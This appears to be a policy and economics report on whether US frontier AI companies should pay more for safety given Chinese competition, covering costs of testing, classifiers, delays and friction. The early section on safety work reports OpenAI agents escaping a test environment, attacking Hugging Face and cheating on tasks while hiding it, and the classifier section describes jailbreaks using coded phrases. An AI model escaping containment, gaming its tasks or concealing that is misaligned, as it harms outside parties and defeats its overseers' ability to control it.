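# Whether US frontier AI companies should bear more of the cost of safety, given competition from Chinese developers

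## The question and how it arose

A handful of American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Companies in China build systems that come fairly close, with far less money and far fewer specialised chips. Systems from either country can do harm, and reducing that harm takes staff time, computing power and months of delay, and sometimes loses a company customers. People disagree about how much of this burden the American companies should accept. Some argue that the richest developers have enough money to spend more and wait longer than they do. Others reply that a burden that falls only on American companies helps their Chinese competitors and leaves the world no safer.

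In this report, a *frontier AI company* is one that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Safety cost* means the money, computing power, staff time, delay or lost revenue that a developer accepts to make a system safer or to show that it is safe.

### The companies

The main American AI companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models. Investors have given these companies very large sums. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest share listing in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

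Some Chinese developers are established giants with other businesses: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the phone maker Xiaomi. Others are start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (which makes GLM) and MiniMax. They are small by American standards. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised by the time of publication with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These comparisons suit the start-ups better than the giants, since Alibaba or ByteDance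 can pay for AI with income from shopping or advertising.

The gap in *compute* is also wide. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The leading American companies have roughly sixteen times as much of it as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes this estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Part of the gap is the intended result of US *export controls*, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chinese companies get around the controls through smuggling and, above all, by renting data centres in other countries, but the controls still limit their access to chips. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and an analyst in EconoTimes' *Chinese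 AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributes the delay to the chip rules.

Most Chinese developers publish their best systems as *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own or their partners' servers. 80,000 Hours points out that open release earns little but spreads a model quickly, including among American users. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who argues that pursuing wide adoption suits China's strengths in industry and mid-level talent better than competing on compute would. Open release probably also appeals to developers short of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware. The choice matters for safety because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have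 downloaded it, or monitor what they do with it.

Chinese developers also learn from American ones. In *distillation*, a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, among others, of doing this to Claude on a large scale. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Distillation is one form of *fast following*, in which a developer saves effort by following the leader. A follower can also buy older training data at a discount or skip experiments that have already failed for someone else. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of the one in front.

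### What safety work is for

Developers do safety work to prevent misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using an AI system to help with something destructive, and developers worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that users in countries it did not name had tried to use Claude for research that could help build bioweapons (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse such requests, filter inputs and outputs, test models before release, and guard the parameters against theft.

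Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developer did not ask for, and the developer fails to notice or cannot stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the odds of this are not fixed. They depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has reason to like this view because his company sells AI. But people who want the company to spend more on safety also need the view to be right, because the spending could not reduce the risk if the odds were fixed.

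Leaving each company to decide how much safety it wants is a problem because part of the harm would fall on other people. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's *agents* (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, with access to tools) broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin describes the agents as cheating on their assigned tasks and concealing it. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the target was a different company, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its test. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's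 forecast, and he gives no calculation for it, but part of the harm would fall on people outside the company whatever the amount.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. For example, a factory that does not pay for polluting a river will clean up less than the people downstream would like. An AI company bears some of the cost of its own accidents, through lost customers and lawsuits, and Amodei thinks competition can also reward care. He reports that recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic for its safety practices, and that the rivals then took an interest in those practices. He is describing his own firm, however, and gives no figures. He also acknowledges that commercial pressure works against care, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this effect is much the stronger of the two while a few lightly regulated companies compete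 for customers and investors.

### China in the American argument, 2018 to 2025

American executives were citing China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that governments should wait until something bad happened before regulating AI, because China was not stopping. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks cited both remarks when GPT-4 was the strongest model, and called "regulate or compete" a false dilemma because the American lead looked large enough to leave time for guardrails, even ones that slowed innovation somewhat.

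The same rivalry has served quite different policies. In October 2022 the Biden administration used it to justify export controls on advanced chips, a burden on China and on American chip sellers. Two years later opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, used it against a burden on American developers. A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer, which traces this history, concludes that the industry has oversold the race. (The publication discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, which also has close links to Anthropic.)

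DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office, and it rivalled the best American models. The month before, DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the base model for R1, cost about $6 million, when American developers were spending tens of millions. The chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would hamper its own. He later put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian thinks many people in Washington are still in shock from January 2025, although Chinese models have continued to trail American ones in evaluations over the past year.

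### The calls for pacing in 2026

In 2026, heads of the leading companies began to ask for a slowdown themselves. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had already signed a letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Hugging Face attack happened the same summer, and there were similar, milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

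On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible, without stopping. His reasons for pacing were the Hugging Face attack and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. His plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed only to this step. The later steps are common limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with governments such as China's.

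Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within a day and also promised embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the call too, but he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk was describing a *release delay*, which means holding a finished model back from the public while development continues. It differs from pacing, including in how it affects a competitor who learns from published models.

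Governments were less receptive. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give China the competitive edge and that the companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that there was little difference between Amodei and Johnson and that both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The US and Chinese governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

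Some action followed in the autumn. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, and a later company statement said this came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also called for a federal law that would impose pacing on every American frontier company. He thinks states should mostly stay free to go further, so he opposes broad *preemption*, in which a federal law stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI capability may run ahead of people.

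### Two arguments and three questions

Those who think American frontier companies should pay more for safety argue that these companies have many times the money and compute of their Chinese rivals, and that they build the systems whose failures could do the most damage, much of it to people who neither own the systems nor profit from them. On this view, a company that creates such a risk and can afford to reduce it should do so, even if poorer competitors do less. Supporters also argue that the American companies could give up some of their lead for safety and still be ahead.

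The case against concerns *unilateral restraint*, which means slowing down, holding back or spending on safety without a matching step by rivals. Opponents argue that this would slow American companies while Chinese developers, who are months rather than years behind, carry on. If the Chinese developers overtook them, the most powerful technology in history would be in the hands of companies that answer to an authoritarian government. American restraint would then have achieved little safety and lost the influence needed to achieve more.

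Many people accept parts of both positions. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI, and its chief executive wants to slow down. He reconciles these views by saying that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. So it helps to break the dispute into separate questions.

*Can the companies pay?* This is a financial question, and the answer may depend on whether a safety measure requires money or time. A company with $81 billion in new capital can hire more safety researchers, but it can't use that money to recover six lost weeks.

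Whether the companies ought to pay depends on a principle as well as on how much money they have. The obvious candidate is *ability to pay*, which holds that those with more resources should bear a larger share of a common cost. Someone could accept this principle and still think that taxpayers or customers should pay part of the cost or, like Karpf, that the companies should not be the ones to set the pace.

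*What would happen to US companies' lead if they bore more of the cost of safety?* The answer depends on how Chinese developers would respond and on whether "lead" means months of capability, compute, or number of users. Most estimates put the US six or seven months ahead in capability. It is much less clear how many months would be enough to slow down safely. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, and none of them had a clear answer.

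The competitive risk also depends on whether one American company slows down or all of them do. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone will probably lose ground to another American company before it loses ground to DeepSeek. Martin calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. A law that bound every American developer could remove that worry, but companies would still have to worry about Chinese competitors.

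## What safety costs consist of and how large they are

People who argue about the cost of safety often have different costs in mind. Supporters of stricter rules may be thinking of a test that costs a thousandth as much as training the model, while opponents may be thinking of the revenue a developer misses and the customers it loses to a competitor when a finished model is held back for months.

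There are five main kinds of safety cost. A developer spends money directly on tests, security and staff. It uses computing power to screen users' requests and the model's answers. It delays training runs or releases. It loses sales when it holds a model back or sells a restricted version. Its researchers also get less done because they must wait for approvals and explain their work to reviewers; participants in this debate call this *friction*. Public figures exist for testing and screening. The evidence on lost sales and friction consists mostly of anecdotes and executives' remarks, although these costs could easily be larger.

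### Testing, security and staff

Most estimates of direct spending concern *pre-deployment evaluations*, the tests a developer runs before release to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. In some tests, people act as attackers, while others measure how much the model improves a person's ability to do something like build a bomb. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, priced a good set of such tests at around $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini, or 0.3% of the estimated $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, a group that favoured mandatory testing. The group's own report, *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), put the cost at under 0.5% of upfront training costs. Both estimates are dated because they describe much smaller models, and Wilson did not expect training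 costs to reach $1 billion until 2027.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a newer estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025. He estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test publicly available models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work, because companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Even at the low end of that range, testing would add only 0.1% to the cost of training.

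Alexander then asked some people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost came from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He had heard that safety campaigners would probably ask next for third-party audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he put at "maybe another 1%". His total estimate is therefore 1% to 2% of the cost of a training run.

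Alexander's estimate covers bills that mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and report the results. It excludes pacing, compulsory waiting periods, and rules for the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. He thinks rules for these users could do more damage than safety tests, because they burden small organisations that have no compliance department and may give up on AI.

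The $25 billion estimate for a single training run looks too high, at least for Anthropic. According to the company's prospectus, as summarised in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which included running Claude for customers as well as training new models. Correcting the estimate makes little difference, because at that rate Anthropic would spend about $18 billion in a year, and $25 million is 0.14% of that.

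Wilson's prediction that testing would become cheaper relative to training as training became more expensive has held up less well. Alexander's figure for testing is about a hundred times hers, and his figure for training is about 130 times the one she used for Gemini, so testing still costs about a tenth of a percent of what training costs. The comparison is weak evidence, because they priced different things and neither had a company's accounts. Still, it makes sense that testing becomes more expensive as models become more capable, because there is more to test for.

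The estimates also leave out the cost of guarding a model's parameters. Rohit Krishnan points out in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company would guard an asset worth billions of dollars even if it did not care about safety, so it is hard to say how much of the security budget counts as a safety cost. He adds that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, since customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't make things up. A commenter on his essay noted that the leading companies already do almost everything in the 2025 bills voluntarily. If so, such a law would add almost nothing to the considerable cost of their existing safety work.

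Skilled staff for safety work are harder to get than safety tests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that make Claude more capable. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it moved about 2% of its staff. Anthropic was already paying their salaries, so it mainly gave up the capability work they would otherwise have done. Even a very rich company can't replace such people quickly. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has offered as much as $1 billion to a single AI researcher.

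### Computing power for safeguards

A developer pays for tests once per model, but pays for some safeguards every time somebody uses the model. The best published figures are for Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, which are filters that screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

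Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7%, a large increase for one safeguard against one family of dangers, because a second AI model had to read everything that went into and came out of the first. Anthropic researchers reported a similar figure, about 25%, for using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

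Improving the filter initially made it more expensive. The company replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that read the whole exchange, because an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless you know that the question used the phrase as code for chemical reagents. This more than halved successful jailbreaks by human testers but raised the computing cost by 50%. The engineers then added a cheap filter that checked every exchange first and passed only suspicious ones to the expensive filter. For the cheap filter they eventually used a *probe*, a very simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer. The conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the resulting system costs a fortieth as much to run as the filter that reads every exchange in full.

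The new system adds about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and works better than the previous one. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked across many questions.

If the whole $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 had gone on answering customers, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost about $2.1 billion over those six months, and an overhead of 1% about $90 million. The real amounts would be lower, because part of the bill was for training. Treating the price of a safeguard as fixed can be misleading, because research made this one more than twenty times cheaper about a year after Anthropic described the first version.

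The 1% figure warrants caution because Anthropic measured its own product and the classifiers block only a narrow class of requests. They do not monitor agents that work for hours inside a company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face. Such monitoring could cost much more because there is far more material to review and no short list of forbidden topics to check for.

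The overhead also depends on the size of the model being protected. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory test on LLaMA-2-13B, a small, old model. Filters, metrics and logging added 88 milliseconds, or 28.4%, to a 310-millisecond response time. A single filter that flags improbable text accounted for nearly half of the added time. The same filters would add a smaller percentage to a large model, which takes longer to answer, so they tend to be a lighter relative burden for the developer with the biggest models.

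### Delay and lost sales

The cost of Anthropic's six-week training delay, which was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, is hard to estimate. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime, and its staff keep working. But the next model will probably arrive six weeks later, and perhaps the one after that will too, since each generation of models helps to build the next.

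Even the six-week figure is uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so outsiders can't check how far it moved. It does accept that the date moved, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a company can get into legal trouble for making a false statement in a prospectus.

A delay costs more once the model is finished and could be earning money. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, which he said probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). He told the Council on Foreign Relations that shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic arguably had the chance to release first but decided to release a little later, which he thinks had "real commercial consequences". In his November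 essay, he claims that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

None of these statements includes a dollar figure, and all of them flatter the company. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But companies list everything that could go wrong in such documents, and the warning doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic has lost. The prospectus also warned that if the company discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). Some of the money spent on testing before release therefore saves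 money later.

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $180 million a day. If a new model would have raised sales by 10% and the company held it back for six weeks, it would lose about $770 million in sales, thirty times Alexander's figure for a year of testing. The 10% is an arbitrary figure for illustration, and some customers would buy later, but others would not wait. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter to a period when people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. If customers move that readily when a competitor's model is better, a company that holds back its best model can expect to lose some of them.

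Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week training delay became news, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. This is weak evidence, though, because Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

A safeguard can also reduce sales by annoying users with refusals of harmless requests. The first constitutional classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer version refused 0.05%, or one in two thousand, in a month of real use. A chemistry student who gets a refusal may well try another chatbot, but at that rate the lost sales are probably minor.

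### Friction inside the company

In his reply to Alexander's essay, Krishnan disputes the 1% to 2% figure mainly on the grounds that safety work slows other work down. He says that the cost of safety work can be added up this way only if the work is strictly separable from everything else the company does, and that this is not true of any organisation. Researchers who have to coordinate with evaluators try out new ideas more slowly, and he thinks that speed matters a great deal, especially if AI systems are about to start improving themselves.

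Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which by his own estimate has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the workforce, and probably a similar share of the budget. But he thinks the department slows the business down by far more than 2.5%. He concedes that Facebook presumably considers this worthwhile, or it wouldn't keep the department.

Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that he had already counted friction. The money for testing came to 0.1%, and he had multiplied that by ten because people at the companies told him about complexity, personnel and delay. These are what Krishnan calls friction, so adding more for friction would count it twice.

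Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as the insiders' view of the extra cost, but replied that Alexander was treating friction as a tax. Krishnan saw it as a structural limit on how fast an organisation can move, which need not be proportional to what the company spends on safety.

Alexander is right about the double counting, so the objection fails in its original form, but Krishnan's second version is better. If every large experiment needs a two-day safety review, the reviewers may cost very little, but the researchers still wait two days, and a bigger budget doesn't shorten the wait. Krishnan offers no evidence of how large this effect is. He doesn't say how much slower Facebook is because of its lawyers, and it's not clear how anyone would know. Alexander's evidence is hardly better, since his factor of ten comes from an unstated number of unnamed people answering an informal question.

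The disagreement matters because slower work does more damage over time than a more expensive training run. If friction slows a company's progress by 2%, the company is about a week behind where it would have been after one year, and two weeks behind after two. If friction slows progress by 10%, the company loses 36 days in the first year, about a sixth of a seven-month lead, and the same again in the second.

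Krishnan also worries about recruitment, because he doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds the companies want to hire would be interested in more compliance work. A commenter who knows researchers in the field disagreed. In this person's experience, most of the work that the EU's AI Act creates for developers of frontier models is applied research on how to evaluate them, which people are generally happy to do, and many strong researchers have moved to Anthropic. Krishnan still thought that most of them would not want to do large amounts of compliance work, though both he and the commenter were judging from the people they know.

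The companies have, or could easily collect, the data that would settle most of this. For each model, they could record when training ended, when the safety tests began and ended, and on how many days the tests were the only thing delaying the release. They could also count how many experiments a research team completes in a month before and after a new review is introduced, ideally starting with one team earlier than another for comparison. Finally, they could double the number of reviewers and see whether delays shrink. If they do, a rich company can reduce friction by spending more. If they stay the same, Krishnan is right that friction is a different kind of limit. Companies have little reason to publish such records, but the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to keep them.

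### Converting money into time

Alexander expresses the cost of safety as a percentage, while people who worry about China usually express the American lead in months. His figures can be used to convert between the two. He does not do this himself, so the rough calculations below are this report's own.

He assumed that American developers had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If safety adds 2% to the cost of training and the budget stays the same, the Americans can afford 2% less compute and the ratio falls from 10 to about 9.8. To turn this into time, assume that every tenfold increase in the ratio is worth the same number of months. The lead is then

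lead = T × log₁₀(compute ratio), where T is 12 to 24 months.

The logarithm of 10 is 1, and the logarithm of 9.8 is about 0.991, so the lead shrinks by a little less than 1%, or three to six days. The table shows the same calculation for larger cost increases.

| Rise in training cost | Compute ratio afterwards | Lead lost if tenfold compute = 12 months | Lead lost if tenfold compute = 24 months |
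|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 2 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 5.0 | 110 days | 220 days |

Safety would have to become very expensive before it delayed American developers by months. Alexander allows that he might be wrong by a factor of ten (the third row) and that there might one day be ten such burdens at once (roughly the last row). He cites the Institute for Progress's claim that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold. That would be a bigger loss than doubling the cost of every American training run.

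A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead in capability (42 of about 213 days). To lose as much time through higher costs alone, American developers would have to pay 14% to 30% more for training, by the formula above. For a $25 billion run, that is an extra $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion.

The conversion depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is probably that compute alone determines the lead. American developers now have about sixteen times as much compute as Chinese developers, which by the formula should give them a lead of 14 to 29 months, but most estimates of the actual lead in capability are six or seven months. Chinese developers evidently make up part of the difference in other ways. If sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only seven months, a 2% rise in costs shortens it by less than two days. Assuming a fixed budget also makes money costs look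 worse than they are. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it can pay for $25 million of tests without buying fewer chips. The computing power that safeguards use is harder to replace, because companies must book much of their capacity years in advance.

The figure of a fifth also rests on the assumptions that all the leading American companies delay, not just Anthropic, that they never make up any of the lost time, and that Chinese developers carry on at the same speed. But researchers may use the six weeks to find a better way of training the model, and Chinese developers who learn from American models may be delayed too. A fifth is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess for a single delay. However, if the whole American industry waited six weeks with every new generation, and nothing restored the lead in between, the lead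 would be gone after five generations.

Wealth therefore helps a great deal with some safety costs but much less with others, such as delays. At 2% of a $25 billion run, Alexander's whole programme would cost $500 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic had in June. Money can save only a little time, for instance when a rich developer runs its tests in parallel or hires a security firm instead of training its own people. Such a developer could also try to catch up after a delay by using more compute, if it could find the chips. That would make sense if the delay was only for securing the model's parameters, because the better security would remain. But Amodei argued in September that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Catching up would defeat the purpose of a slowdown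 made for that reason.

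## Whether richer companies should pay more

A company can be rich enough to bear a cost without having a duty to bear it. People who appeal to ability to pay get from the wealth to the duty with an argument like this:

1. The leading American AI companies have very large resources.
2. The world, including these companies, puts too little into making AI systems safe.
3. The companies could put in a good deal more without crippling themselves.
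4. When a common task needs more resources, those who have the most should normally supply the most.
5. So the leading American AI companies should pay more for safety.

Premise 4 is a moral claim that people rarely state. The philosopher Henry Shue defended a version of it for climate policy in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). The other premises are factual, so evidence can count for or against them.

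The argument supports the conclusion that the companies should pay more than they do now. Much of the public debate is about whether they should pay more than taxpayers and the people who might get hurt, more than smaller companies, or more than Chinese developers. Each of these stronger conclusions needs a further argument. For example, a company could double its safety budget and still leave the public to pay most of the cost. "More" can also mean either more dollars or a larger fraction of what a company has. If every developer spent a tenth of its research budget on safety, OpenAI would pay far more dollars than a Chinese start-up, but the same fraction.

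### What the companies have

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it had to publish them in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, The Indian Express reports from the filing. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over those six months, according to thezvi.

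Anthropic's November listing brought it about $79.4 billion, excluding the proceeds that went to existing shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. A private share sale was to bring another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together with the roughly $131 billion Anthropic held in June, these sums total more than $230 billion.

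Anthropic has already promised much of this money to its suppliers. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with sales running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. Totals that include conditional deals for chips and data centres are higher, at up to $807 billion in a New York Times tally and some $900 billion in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

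OpenAI also has a great deal of money, but it is losing it much faster. Zitron (2026), who saw the audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. Its revenue that year was only $13.07 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion from operations, while Anthropic took in $17 billion and lost $567 million, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

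These figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's loss is "adjusted", which probably means it excludes the shares given to staff. Its adjusted loss for the second quarter was $10.1 billion, but Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the operating loss at $12.3 billion. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026, a Russian news report).

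Google can pay for AI out of the profits of an older business. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $130 billion on revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025. But Alphabet is investing so heavily in data centres that these profits no longer cover all its spending. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a headline on the Chinese business news page *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (每经网, 2026).

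Two Chinese start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu had revenue of about $43 million in 2024 and spent about $300 million on research, while MiniMax had revenue of about $31 million and spent about $190 million. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research that year, roughly 26 times as much as Zhipu and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Both start-ups have grown since, but OpenAI's research spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025.

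Alibaba and the other Chinese giants have much more to spend than these start-ups, and the Chinese state also funds AI firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that state-backed investment funds, called government guidance funds, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Figures for private investment exclude this money. Even so, the leading American companies seem to have far more to spend on AI than the Chinese start-ups, and probably more than the Chinese giants.

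One objection is that a company can be well funded without being profitable. Governments that tax by ability to pay mostly tax income, and OpenAI would owe nothing on that basis because it loses money. But most people would expect an airline to maintain its planes even if it was losing money, and an unprofitable company still chooses how to spend what it has. OpenAI increased its spending on sales and marketing from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025.

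The objection is more convincing about the long run, since a company that depends on investors' money can pay for safety only while they keep supplying it. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities and burned through about $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). At that rate the money would last almost five years, but the operating loss has grown since, and The Decoder warns that a price war with Anthropic and Chinese models could leave OpenAI needing more capital.

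### How much goes to safety

It is harder to find out what the companies spend on safety. Anthropic did not disclose the amount in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

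The best available figure covers one week at Anthropic, which measured how it divided its computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026 and published the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For "AI-driven" research and development, the share was about 12%. Anthropic describes the estimates as conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The week may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic classified its own work.

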